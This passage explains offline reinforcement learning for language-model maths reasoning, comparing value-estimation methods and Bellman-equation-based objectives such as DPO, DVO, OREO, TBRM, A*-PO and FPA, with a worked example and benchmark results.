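Kazemnejad and colleagues directly measured the accuracy of value estimates for partial solutions, using a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common online method, trains a value model, or critic, alongside the policy to make these estimates. VinePPO estimates values from completions of the partial solution. The researchers compared both sets of estimates with reference values, which they obtained by completing each partial solution 256 times and averaging the results.

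The critic did worst at ranking steps. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one about as often as random guessing would for most of training, and improved only slightly later. VinePPO's estimates identified the best step with high accuracy throughout. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization there, while later steps are more varied. VinePPO's errors shrank towards the end, because completions become more predictable as less of the solution remains, which makes averaging more accurate.

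The gap was smaller when measured by the share of estimates within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's share rose from a low level to 65%, against 70–90% for VinePPO. Both methods can meet this threshold more easily when success or failure is nearly certain. If the true value is 0.5, an average of nine completions can't fall within 0.05 of it, because the closest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most of VinePPO's accurate estimates must therefore have come from partial solutions that nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

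Explained variance, the usual check on a critic, would not have revealed this critic's weakness. Its predictions explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, which would normally indicate that it was well trained. But much of that variance comes from differences between problems, so a critic could do well just by recognising which problems are hard and which are easy. Such a critic would be no use for choosing between two steps in the same solution.

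These results come from online training, where the critic has to track a changing policy. A value model trained on a fixed log has a fixed target, so it may do better, but it still has to judge varied late steps from very few examples. Its developers can test it in the same way, by completing each partial solution in a sample many times and checking whether the model ranks the next steps correctly.

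### Learning each value from the next one

A value model can also learn from its own later estimates. In this method, called bootstrapping, training compares the estimated value before a step with the estimated value after it, rather than comparing every prediction with the final score. If one recorded attempt reaches a promising halfway point and another shows how to finish from there, bootstrapping can give a high value to the combined solution, even though no single attempt contains all of it. An overestimate near the end of a solution also raises the estimates for earlier steps.

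Taking the highest estimated value among all possible next tokens can overestimate what a better policy could achieve from an unfinished solution. For a language model, those tokens include thousands that never followed that text in the log. Some of them will have high estimates by mistake, and taking the maximum tends to select them.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this by using only recorded actions. They fit a state value V to the Q-values of the recorded actions with the loss

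w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where w = τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ if it is below.

With τ at 0.5, both kinds of error count equally and V is the ordinary average. With τ above 0.5, underestimating a good action counts more than overestimating a bad one, so V moves up towards the values of the better actions. The result is called an *expectile*. For the four openings of the shirt problem, the expectile is 0.525 at τ = 0.5, 0.635 at τ = 0.7, 0.745 at τ = 0.9 and about 0.795 at τ = 0.99. As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches 0.8, the value of the best opening in the data.

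Fitting then alternates between two updates. The first fits V to an upper expectile of Q, and the second uses ordinary squared error to fit Q(s, a) to the immediate reward plus V at the next state. Repeating these updates extends the preference for better actions to earlier steps in the solution. The value of opening A may then rise above 0.8, because it is no longer based on the model's usual continuation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the result as the approximate value of better-than-average actions, estimated without leaving the range of the data.

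Keeping the two updates separate prevents lucky outcomes from inflating an action's estimated value. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that a high outcome may come from a lucky response by the environment, and that the second update averages over such luck. Applying an expectile directly to final scores would not average over it. With τ at 0.9, this would assign a value of 0.5 to an opening that leads to a correct answer 10% of the time, as B does.

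When a model solves a maths problem without tools, all the randomness comes from its own choices. A policy could therefore achieve a high value for B in principle, by always choosing the recovery that worked. But it might do so by memorising the recovery for that one problem, which would help little on new ones.

The benefits of bootstrapping depend on how well the value model generalises. Kostrikov and colleagues tested their method mainly on simulated robots, where methods that learned only the behaviour policy's value worked well on simple movement but very poorly on mazes that required joining parts of different attempts. Different attempts at a maze often pass through nearly the same position, but two written solutions rarely share the same text after the first few steps, so the value model must give similar values to differently worded solutions that have reached the same point.

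Researchers applied the approach to language in 2022 with implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). They tested it on dialogue and on rewards based on subjective judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic. These tasks differ from long mathematical reasoning, so success on them is weak evidence of how well the method values the steps of a proof.

### Estimating the best value near the starting model

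Developers can also estimate the highest value that the KL-penalised objective allows. For a question x, it is

V*(x) = β · log of the average of exp(r/β),

where r is the score of an answer and the average is over answers written by the reference policy. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate it by taking the average over N sampled answers.

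Suppose a log contains eight answers to the shirt problem from the reference policy, four correct and four wrong, and β is 0.5. For a correct answer, exp(r/β) is exp(2), or 7.39, and for a wrong one it is 1. The average is 4.19, its logarithm is 1.43, and multiplying by β gives an estimated value of 0.72. A correct answer therefore has an estimated advantage of 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, and a wrong one −0.72. The estimated value would be close to the ordinary average of 0.5 if β were very large, and close to 1, the best score among the eight, if β were very small.

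As Brantley and colleagues acknowledge, the estimate is biased because the logarithm is not linear. On average it is too low, but the bias shrinks as N grows, provided the reference policy has a reasonable chance of solving the question. The table compares the true value with the average estimate over all possible sets of eight answers.

| Success rate of the reference policy | β | True V* | Average estimate from 8 answers |
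|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.12 |

The bias is small in every row except the last. On a hard question with a small β, the true value depends almost entirely on rare correct answers. A set of eight answers contains no correct ones 85% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 0.79. Brantley and colleagues suggest filtering out questions with no correct answers as an option, but this reverses the bias, because the estimates that remain for hard questions like this one are all too high.

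This may be why a large β works better for the estimate. Brantley and colleagues estimate values using eight answers and a β of 0.5, to make the estimates smoother, but train the policy with a β of only 0.001. At a β of 0.001, the true value for the shirt problem would be 0.999 instead of 0.74. The advantages they train on are therefore not the optimal ones for the objective used to train the policy.

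A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method still reached 76.2% on a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO, in a little over half the training time. However, only the value estimates came from stored answers. The policy trained online, so the result supports using the estimates as a baseline but does not test offline training.

An estimate for the whole question does not show which step led to the score. To apply the formula partway through a solution, developers need several completions from that point, which again requires the extra computation of the Monte Carlo method.

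### Whose continuation the value assumes

The methods produce different numbers for the same unfinished solution partly because they assume different ways of finishing it.

| Method | Whose continuation it values | Extra text before offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging completions | The model that writes the completions | Several completions for every position |
| Tree search | That model, guided by the search | Many attempts per question |
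| Predicting final scores | The behaviour policy | None |
| Bootstrapping with expectiles | An improved policy that keeps to recorded steps | None |
| Log of the average exponential | The best KL-penalised policy near whoever wrote the answers | None, if the log has several answers per question |

The last method depends on who wrote the answers. If people or another model wrote them, the formula gives the best value reachable while staying close to that author, which may be far from anything the trained model could reach while staying close to its own starting point. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) applies the formula to answers from a slightly older copy of the model. The method updates that copy and clears the stored answers at regular intervals, so the best value it aims for also changes.

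Other estimates become out of date as soon as training changes how the model continues a solution. Suppose the model learns to finish correctly from opening C 95% of the time instead of 50%, and nothing else changes. The value at the start rises from 0.525 to 0.61, and C's advantage changes from −0.025 to +0.34. C is now the best opening, but training on the old estimates would still make the model less likely to choose it.

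Online methods such as VinePPO keep their value estimates up to date by making new ones with the current model. Brantley and colleagues can calculate V* just once because it depends on the reference policy and β, neither of which changes during training. Developers who train offline on the starting model's values have to assume that the model won't change much. Zhang and colleagues build new trees with the latest model before each of three rounds, which keeps the values more current but means that the final model has learned from more than one fixed log.

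## Fitting the model to the estimated values

Even if we know that opening A leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, we need an objective to determine how often the model should write A. The KL-penalised objective does this by relating the probability of each step to the values before and after it. Most of the methods below train a model to satisfy this relationship on existing text. They differ in where the values come from and in how much text counts as one action.

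### How values determine probabilities

Suppose the model is partway through a solution, at state s, and Q(s, a) is the best KL-penalised score it can expect after each possible step a. A policy π then earns, on average,

Σ π(a|s) · [Q(s, a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))].

Two definitions simplify this sum:

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

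The definition of V makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. Substituting V and π* into the sum gives V(s) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same. So π* is the best policy, and V(s) is the largest value the sum can take in this state.

Taking logarithms of the second definition gives β log(π*/π_ref) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Adding a step to a text leads to exactly one new state s′, so Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus V(s′). Therefore

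β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

This is the *soft Bellman equation*. The left side contains the log-ratio, which measures how much the best policy has changed the probability of a step. The right side is the step's advantage, calculated with values that include the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a policy and a value function satisfy the equation for every state and action, both are optimal.

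In the shirt example, let training change only the first step, so that the model finishes its solutions as before. The values after the four openings are then their success rates. With β at 0.25, the value at the start is

0.25 × log(0.50·e^3.2 + 0.30·e^0.4 + 0.19·e^2 + 0.01) = 0.662.

| First step | Starting probability | Value after it | Value after it minus 0.662 | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
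| A | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.138 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | −0.562 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.5 | −0.162 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | −0.662 | 0.0007 |

For opening A, the log-ratio is 0.138/0.25, or 0.55, which multiplies its probability by 1.74. The improved policy succeeds 74.7% of the time, up from 52.5%. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.085 from that success rate gives the starting value of 0.662. Opening C loses almost half its probability, even though its ordinary advantage was only −0.025, because the equation compares its value with the improved policy's starting value.

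The equation suits stored text because it holds for a step no matter who wrote it. Developers can take any step in the log, calculate the difference between the two sides of the equation, and adjust the model to reduce that difference. But this directly constrains the model only on steps in the log. If no attempt opens with D, the training data doesn't directly determine how likely the model should make D.

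### Copying good attempts more strongly

Weighted likelihood is a simple method based on the formula for π*. If the logged attempts came from the reference policy, weighting each one by exp(r/β) makes the log resemble a sample from the best policy. Developers then train the model to imitate the attempts, updating it more strongly on those with larger weights.

If a log has four correct and four wrong answers to the shirt problem, setting β to 0.25 makes each correct answer count 54.6 times as much as a wrong one, and the correct answers make up 98% of the total weight. With β at 1, they make up 73%. As β approaches zero, their share approaches 100%, and the method becomes imitation of the correct answers. Researchers often call this limiting case rejection sampling.

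Weighting whole answers also reinforces mistakes in answers that recover and end up correct, such as opening B, which begins about 6% of the reference policy's correct answers. The method also makes the model depend on whoever wrote the log, because the weights adjust the probabilities of the stored attempts without reference to the starting model. If people wrote the attempts, the model moves towards an improved version of how those people answer.

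In *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) use the same exponential weights to learn about partial solutions. GN-IVO takes several answers to one question and cuts them all after the same randomly chosen number of steps. For each opening part, it divides the current model's probability by the older model's, then rescales these ratios into shares that add up to 1 across the group. Training moves the shares towards the answers' weights, rescaled in the same way. If an opening part's share is too large, training directly lowers its probability, which plain weighted imitation never does.

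Choi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this procedure recovers the soft value of each partial solution up to a constant. Rescaling within the group removes the constant, and the procedure needs no separate value model. However, they generate a new group of answers from the latest policy at each iteration, so their results come from training on fresh text, not from using the same loss on one fixed log.

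### Comparing two answers

DPO also follows from the soft Bellman equation. Adding up the equation over all the steps of an answer y to a question x cancels every value between the first and the last. The value after the final step is zero, which leaves

r(y) = V(x) + β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

DPO's developers designed it for human preferences, where people say which of two answers they prefer but give neither a score. The usual model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ equal to σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both answers start from the same question, so V(x) cancels in the subtraction. The training loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is therefore

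−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

This cancellation makes DPO convenient because it removes the need to estimate a value. Wang and colleagues argue that it also has two drawbacks for reasoning tasks. First, training needs a better and a worse answer to the same question, even though a checker has already scored each answer on its own. Second, the equation now applies only to the sum over the answer, so it no longer determines how much each step should contribute.

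Suppose the preferred answer opens with B and recovers, while the rejected one opens with A and makes a mistake when adding the tax. DPO increases the total log-ratio of the first answer relative to the second, which can make B more likely and A less likely. Other pairs will usually have the opposite effect, since most answers that open with A are correct. This is one way DPO can learn some credit assignment, as Rafailov and colleagues found, but it needs many pairs to do so.

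The preference model also fits checked answers poorly. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the model predicts that a judge would prefer the correct one 73% of the time, but in pairs built with an answer checker, the correct answer wins every time. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, without ever reaching a minimum. A regression on scores instead trains the two values of β times the log-ratio to differ by exactly 1.

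### Fitting each step to a value calculated beforehand

Zhang and colleagues keep the step-by-step equation and fill in the values before training. Their method, Direct Value Optimization (DVO), minimises

½ · (β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − (r(s, a) + V̂(s′) − V̂(s)))²

averaged over the stored steps, where V̂ is an estimate from tree search or a value model. Training needs only the policy and the frozen reference policy in memory.

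For the attempt that opens with B and then recovers, the targets are the advantages from the earlier example: −0.425, +0.85 and +0.05. DVO therefore makes the mistake less likely and the correction more likely, even though both are part of the same correct answer. Values from tree search are average scores rather than soft values, so the regression targets do not correspond exactly to the best KL-penalised policy.

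In each of three rounds, Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 maths problems and used their final answers but not their worked solutions. They ran a tree search on each problem and picked four positive and four negative training examples from each tree. The comparison methods started from the same first-round trees. "Imitation" in the table means training on correct paths from the trees, and Step-DPO compares pairs of steps instead of pairs of answers. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

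| Method | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B, MATH | Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | Llama-3-70B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.6% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 34.9% |
| Imitation | 75.6% | 23.4% | 86.3% | 34.8% |
| DPO | 75.3% | 22.3% | 82.7% | 32.6% |
| Step-DPO | 76.6% | 23.3% | 87.7% | 36.7% |
| DVO | 80.6% | 26.5% | 90.7% | 40.3% |

Using finer steps explains only part of the gain, since Step-DPO also works on steps and improved much less. When Zhang and colleagues applied their regression to whole answers, it did worse than the step version but still better than DPO. Fitting numerical values seems to have helped in its own right, perhaps because a comparison records only which step was better, not by how much.

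DVO was sensitive to β, and its accuracy fell when β was above or below 0.1. Its advantage was smaller outside maths. It beat Step-DPO by 0.3 to 2 percentage points on three of four sets of common-sense and science questions and lost narrowly on the fourth.

Each round of this training is offline, but the latest model generates new trees for it, so the final scores do not measure how much the model would have improved by training on a single log.

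### Learning the values during training

Wang and colleagues avoid tree search by training a value model alongside the policy, in a method called OREO (Offline Reasoning Optimization). They add up the soft Bellman equation from a given token to the end of the answer:

V(s_t) = R − β Σ log(π(a_i|s_i)/π_ref(a_i|s_i)), summed over all tokens i from t onwards,

where R is the final score. At every token, the value model learns to predict the right side, and the policy learns to make the two sides agree. In the policy's update, only the log-ratio of token t can change, while the later ones count as constants. Otherwise a token near the end would appear in the equation of every token before it and would receive much larger updates than a token near the start.

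A single stored answer gives a noisy target, which the value model evens out by learning from many answers.

Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question for the smaller of two maths models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and gave correct answers a reward of 1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they sampled 16 answers per question and kept at most four correct and four wrong ones.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath-7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath-7B, MATH |
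|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before offline training | 73.5% | 47.5% | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9% | 50.3% | 83.6% | 47.2% |
| DPO | 74.4% | 49.2% | 82.4% | 47.2% |
| OREO | 77.3% | 52.5% | 85.9% | 49.2% |

These models trained on one fixed log, so this is a cleaner test of offline training than DVO's three rounds. OREO beats rejection sampling on MATH by about two percentage points for each model, or around 100 of the 5,000 test problems. That difference is probably too large to come from the choice of test problems alone, but the table gives only one result per method, with no error bars for variation between training runs.

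OREO's lead was larger on simulated household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, where it completed 79.1%, against 68.7% for rejection sampling and 69.4% for DPO. In familiar rooms, rejection sampling nearly matched it, with 79.3% against 80.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to OREO's ability to learn from failed attempts, which rejection sampling does not use. There were only 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, so OREO's lead over rejection sampling there amounts to 14 tasks.

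OREO did worse when the equation was applied once to the whole answer than when it was applied to each token. Applying it to each reasoning step worked about as well as applying it to each token, and slightly better on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suspect that an inaccurate value model adds noise when it evaluates every token, which could explain why the finest division brought no clear benefit.

The equation alone doesn't explain OREO's results either. Another method, Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO), combines a policy and a value model in nearly the same way. Wang and colleagues reimplemented DQO and reached only 49.4% on MATH with the 1.5B model, about the same as DPO. Unlike DQO, OREO includes an extra KL term and treats later log-ratios as constants. If the reimplementation is fair, details like these account for much of the improvement.

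The DVO and OREO results are early and come from models that others have since surpassed. Before training, Llama-3-8B solved under a quarter of the MATH problems, while the Qwen2.5-7B model that Brantley and colleagues used a few months later solved 62.8% of a 500-problem subset. A stronger model makes different mistakes, so the gains may not carry over to it.

### Reading the value from the model's own outputs

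OREO's second network uses memory and needs its own training. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this network by using the raw scores, or *logits*, that a language model already calculates for every candidate token and converts into probabilities. Adding the same amount to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged, so their overall level can carry extra information. The method uses this level to represent the value of the text so far.

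In this method, TBRM, the logit of token a after text s serves as its Q-value. The value of s is V(s) = log Σ exp(logit), and the log-probability of a token is its logit minus V(s). Adding up the soft Bellman equation over the answer cancels the values in between, and TBRM minimises what remains:

(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(y)/β + V(x))².

This is DPO's starting equation divided by β, with the model's own V(x) in place of the unknown starting value. The method needs only one answer per question and no comparison, but like DPO, it applies the equation only to whole answers.

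OREO's experiments give some reason to doubt that one network can represent both the policy and the values well. Wang and colleagues compared their value model with the values implied by the policy's probabilities. In one problem, the step "$50 + $30 = $80" added the wrong amounts, and the value model's estimate fell from 0.816 to 0.385 after it. The policy's implied values moved much less, and in a harder example they favoured the wrong step. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a policy has to score all possible next tokens from a single internal summary, while a value model can read the text with the new step included. These were individual examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

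Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM approaches the best KL-penalised policy even when other models or people wrote the training text, provided the model can represent the solution. This proof covers offline training, but their experiments generated fresh answers. They report that TBRM scored an average of 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO on six maths benchmarks, and that it outperformed PPO with 22.5% less training time. In their draft, they claim that TBRM consistently outperforms both methods, but in the version published at NeurIPS they claim only that it matches or surpasses them.

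TBRM performed slightly worse than GRPO in a later test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, identify a fault in its loss. If every score is zero, the model should stay as it is, but TBRM changes it anyway because V(x) is generally not zero in the starting model. Their method, ReVal, replaces V(x) with V(x) − V_ref(x), its change since the start. When every score is zero, the loss then starts at zero and the model stays unchanged.

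ReVal also trains on each answer more than once. At every iteration, the current model writes 1,024 new answers, which replace the oldest ones in a store of 5,120. ReVal then updates the model twice, using answers from the whole store. Each answer stays in the store for five iterations and contributes to two updates on average. ReVal is therefore off-policy, but it is not offline because it keeps generating new answers.

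The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, six in mathematics and one in science, with 16 answers per question. The first model had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% | 25.7% |
| GRPO | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| TBRM | 42.3% | 36.9% |
| ReVal | 45.6% | 39.6% |

The two teams' accuracy figures are closer for TBRM than for GRPO. On AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TBRM's developers report up to 30.5%, and Wang, Li and colleagues measured 30.8%. Their GRPO run reached 34.8%, higher than both TBRM and ReVal (34.0%). So whether a value-based method beats GRPO can depend on how well the researchers run GRPO.

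Reusing answers helped less in full training than in small tests. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained on a single question, GRPO needed on average 4.3 times as many steps as ReVal to reach a high score. On the full dataset, with one answer per question, ReVal reduced the time to peak performance from 7.5 hours to about 6.2, an 18% saving. The total time depended largely on the number of generation rounds, 470 for ReVal and 580 for GRPO, because generating text took about 13 times as long as an update.

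The gain on the 7B model also depended on subtracting the question's average score from each reward, as GRPO does, and on replacing the reference policy with the current model every 200 steps. With a fixed reference policy, performance stopped improving after about 200 steps. As the model moved away from the reference policy, the log-ratio grew until it balanced the reward, leaving little to learn. The soft Bellman equation predicts this, since the best policy for a given β is only a limited distance from the reference. Repeatedly replacing the reference policy removes that limit, so the model can move much further than β would suggest.

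### Estimating the starting value once

The whole-answer equation has only one unknown apart from the policy: the starting value of the question. Brantley and colleagues estimate it from eight stored answers by the reference policy, using the log of the average exponential. Their method, A*-PO, then minimises

(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (r(y) − V̂*(x)))².

The shirt problem has a true success rate of 52.5%, so with β at 0.25 the starting value is 0.843. The target for a correct answer is 1 − 0.843 = 0.157, which multiplies its probability by 1.87. The target for a wrong answer is −0.843, which divides its probability by 29. A policy that met both targets would be correct 98% of the time. The earlier example reached only 75% because training could not change anything after the first step.

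Every correct answer gets the same increase, but the probability of opening with B still falls from 0.30 to about 0.07 because most answers that open with B are wrong. Fitting whole answers therefore also assigns credit to steps, provided there are enough answers. If the log has only eight answers per question, two or three of them open with B, and whether any of those ends up correct is a matter of chance. Step values help most when the log is small compared with the number of possible solution paths.

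Brantley and colleagues train the policy online, on one fresh answer per question. Their method, A*-PO, saved time and kept the model close to the reference policy. The 7B model's final KL divergence was 0.078, compared with 0.172 for GRPO and 0.133 for PPO. A 1.5B reasoning model was about equally accurate with all three methods, averaging 21.6% with A*-PO, 21.5% with PPO and 21.0% with GRPO on four sets of competition problems.

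Since the equation holds for text from any source, fresh answers are not strictly necessary. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* describes OAPL, which uses nearly the same loss on older answers. Online methods usually correct for older answers by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. These weights become erratic as the two models diverge, and developers often have to cap them or discard data. OAPL avoids the weights by using the model that wrote the answers as its reference policy. The loss then already measures how far the current model has moved from the model that wrote them, so the answers need no correction.

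In the maths experiments, OAPL's developers updated the generating copy of a 4-billion-parameter model every 50 training steps. They compared it with GRPO using answers at most one step old. OAPL did better on all three competition benchmarks, averaged over three runs, and still trained stably with updates only every 100 steps. However, they reported each run's highest accuracy during training, which overstates the performance of any method whose results fluctuate. They also tried several values of β for OAPL and kept the combination that worked best. Like Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online runs, these experiments test infrequent updates rather than training on a fixed log.

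The code experiment with OAPL came much closer to offline training. It started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which generated eight programs for each problem in the training set of DeepCoder, a model that another team had trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. After problems with no correct program were removed, the model trained on the rest for one pass, about 400 updates, without generating any new programs. It then generated a second set of programs for 4,000 of the problems and trained on that set for four passes.

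On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder, whether the models had one attempt per problem or many. It used about 200,000 generated programs, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder. Many of DeepCoder's programs had a shorter length limit, but even counting each of those as half a program, DeepCoder used about 580,000, nearly three times as many.

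Two choices may have favoured OAPL in this comparison. Its developers tested the model after each of the four final passes and reported the best result. They also could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with the lower figure they measured. However, they did not tune OAPL's settings for code, and DeepCoder's developers had added several refinements to GRPO. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from programs generated hundreds of updates earlier, but reaching the final score required a second log from the partly trained model.

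## Learning from wrong solutions without damaging right ones

The soft Bellman equation gives each attempt a target, so it limits how far training should lower the probability of a wrong one. A simpler approach sets no target. It raises the probability of right attempts and lowers that of wrong ones, without a value model or pairs of answers. Lu and colleagues trained PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 this way. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, a paper they revised in August 2026, write the objective as the average over the log of

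R × π(y|x)^(1/|y|).

R is +1 for a right attempt and −1 for a wrong one, and |y| is the number of tokens in the attempt. The exponent turns the probability of the whole attempt into a typical probability per token. An attempt of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 7 in 10 billion, but its length-normalised probability is 0.9.

Training follows the gradient of this objective, which for one attempt is

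(1/|y|) × R × π(y|x)^(1/|y|) × ∇ log π(y|x).

The reward R determines whether the update makes the attempt more or less likely. The middle factor, the attempt's probability under the model, is a weight that makes unlikely attempts count for less. The last factor, the score term, is the direction of parameter change that raises the attempt's log-probability fastest.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* what goes wrong without that weight. The objective then includes the logarithm of each wrong attempt's probability, which has no lower bound, so training can always improve the objective by making a wrong attempt even less likely. In online training, the model soon stops producing the attempt, so the updates stop too. In offline training, the updates continue because the stored attempt is used again on every pass through the data.

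The weight limits this gain, but the push against a wrong token starts to shrink only once the token's probability falls below one half. For a single token with probability p, the score term pushes the token's logit by 1 − p. Multiplying by the weight gives a push of p(1 − p), which grows from 0.09 when p is 0.9 to a maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5.

### How a wrong attempt drags down a right one

Consider two solutions to the shirt problem that differ only in the last step:

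- Right: "25% off leaves $30. Adding the tax gives $33 in total."
- Wrong: "25% off leaves $30. Adding the tax gives $40 in total."

The wrong solution adds $10 instead of 10%. The two solutions are identical up to the final amount, so training on the right one raises the probability of the shared words and training on the wrong one lowers it. If the log has one copy of each, with equal weight, these effects cancel. If it has three wrong copies and one right one, training lowers the probability of the discount step three times for each time it raises it, even though the step is correct. At the amount itself, training makes "$33" more likely and "$40" less likely, as intended. Both solutions continue with "in total", and the model processes the two contexts in much the same way, so lowering the probability of those words after "$40" also tends to lower it after "$33".

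Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this *gradient entanglement*. They show that a small DPO update changes the log-probability of the preferred answer in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l,

where g_w and g_l are the score terms of the preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answer becomes less likely whenever the second quantity is larger than the first. Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The preferred answer's log-probability then changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the rejected answer's by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, in the same units. Both answers have become less likely, but the DPO loss improves because the gap between them has grown.

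Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of words shared between preferred and rejected answers by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answer was the single word "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the preferred answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". A worked maths solution and a wrong attempt at the same problem share far more text than these answers do.

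Oh and colleagues compared the updates from preferred and rejected answers on competition maths, film reviews and general conversations. The two updates opposed each other most strongly on maths, where the gradients from wrong answers were also consistently larger than those from right answers. In the example above, the right answer loses probability under these conditions.

Online training can have the same problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that the probability of right answers often rises little or even falls during GRPO training, and calls this "lazy likelihood displacement".

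### Weighting updates by where training is heading

Future Policy Approximation (FPA) tries to reduce the push against a wrong attempt before it does much damage. It keeps the plain method's update but replaces the weight with an estimate of the attempt's future probability. For each token position, it takes the current model's logits h and the starting model's logits h_ref, then extends the change between them:

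ĥ = h + λ(h − h_ref).

Converting ĥ into probabilities gives π̂, the estimated future policy. The update becomes

(1/|y|) × R × π̂(y|x)^(1/|y|) × ∇ log π(y|x),

with π̂ treated as a constant. Setting λ to 0 gives the plain method again, and a larger λ looks further ahead.

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and initially gives the wrong one a probability of 0.9. The table shows how strongly each method pushes against that token as its probability falls, with λ = 2.

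| Current probability | Push from the plain method | Estimated future probability | Push from FPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

FPA has almost stopped pushing by the time the plain method pushes hardest. The change is less abrupt in a full solution, because the weight is a geometric average over all its tokens and training barely changes many of them. The estimate has the opposite effect on right attempts. If a right token's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, its weight becomes 0.77, so FPA reinforces it more strongly.

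The method assumes that logits keep moving in roughly the same direction during training. Oh and colleagues tested this by extrapolating from a model after 5,000 steps of plain training and comparing the result with the same model after 20,000 steps. With λ at 2, the KL divergence between them was 0.67, compared with 12.69 without extrapolation. However, FPA changes the course of training, so π̂ may predict the results of further plain training better than those of further training with FPA.

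### What FPA gained

Oh and colleagues generated eight attempts at each of about 12,000 competition maths problems and removed problems whose attempts were all correct or all incorrect. Each model trained on one fixed log of its own attempts. The researchers used held-out problems to decide when to stop training. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
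|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% | 43.6% | 29.6% |
| Imitating right attempts | 40.8% | 45.7% | 29.0% |
| DPO | 47.9% | 45.6% | 29.7% |
| A*-PO, trained offline | 44.8% | 46.0% | 29.6% |
| Plain method | 46.3% | 47.4% | 29.7% |
| FPA | 51.8% | 49.4% | 30.9% |

Training on wrong attempts clearly helped Qwen3-4B-Base, since even the plain method beat imitation by more than five points. A*-PO's result may understate its offline performance, because its β of 0.001 came from a version that trained on fresh answers and the only other value tested was smaller.

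The 51.8% for FPA came from the best of three runs with different random seeds. Averaged over all three, FPA scored 50.9%, DPO 47.0% and the plain method 46.7%, so FPA led the plain method by about four points rather than five and a half. That lead is still large compared with the variation between runs, as each method's standard deviation was about one point or less.

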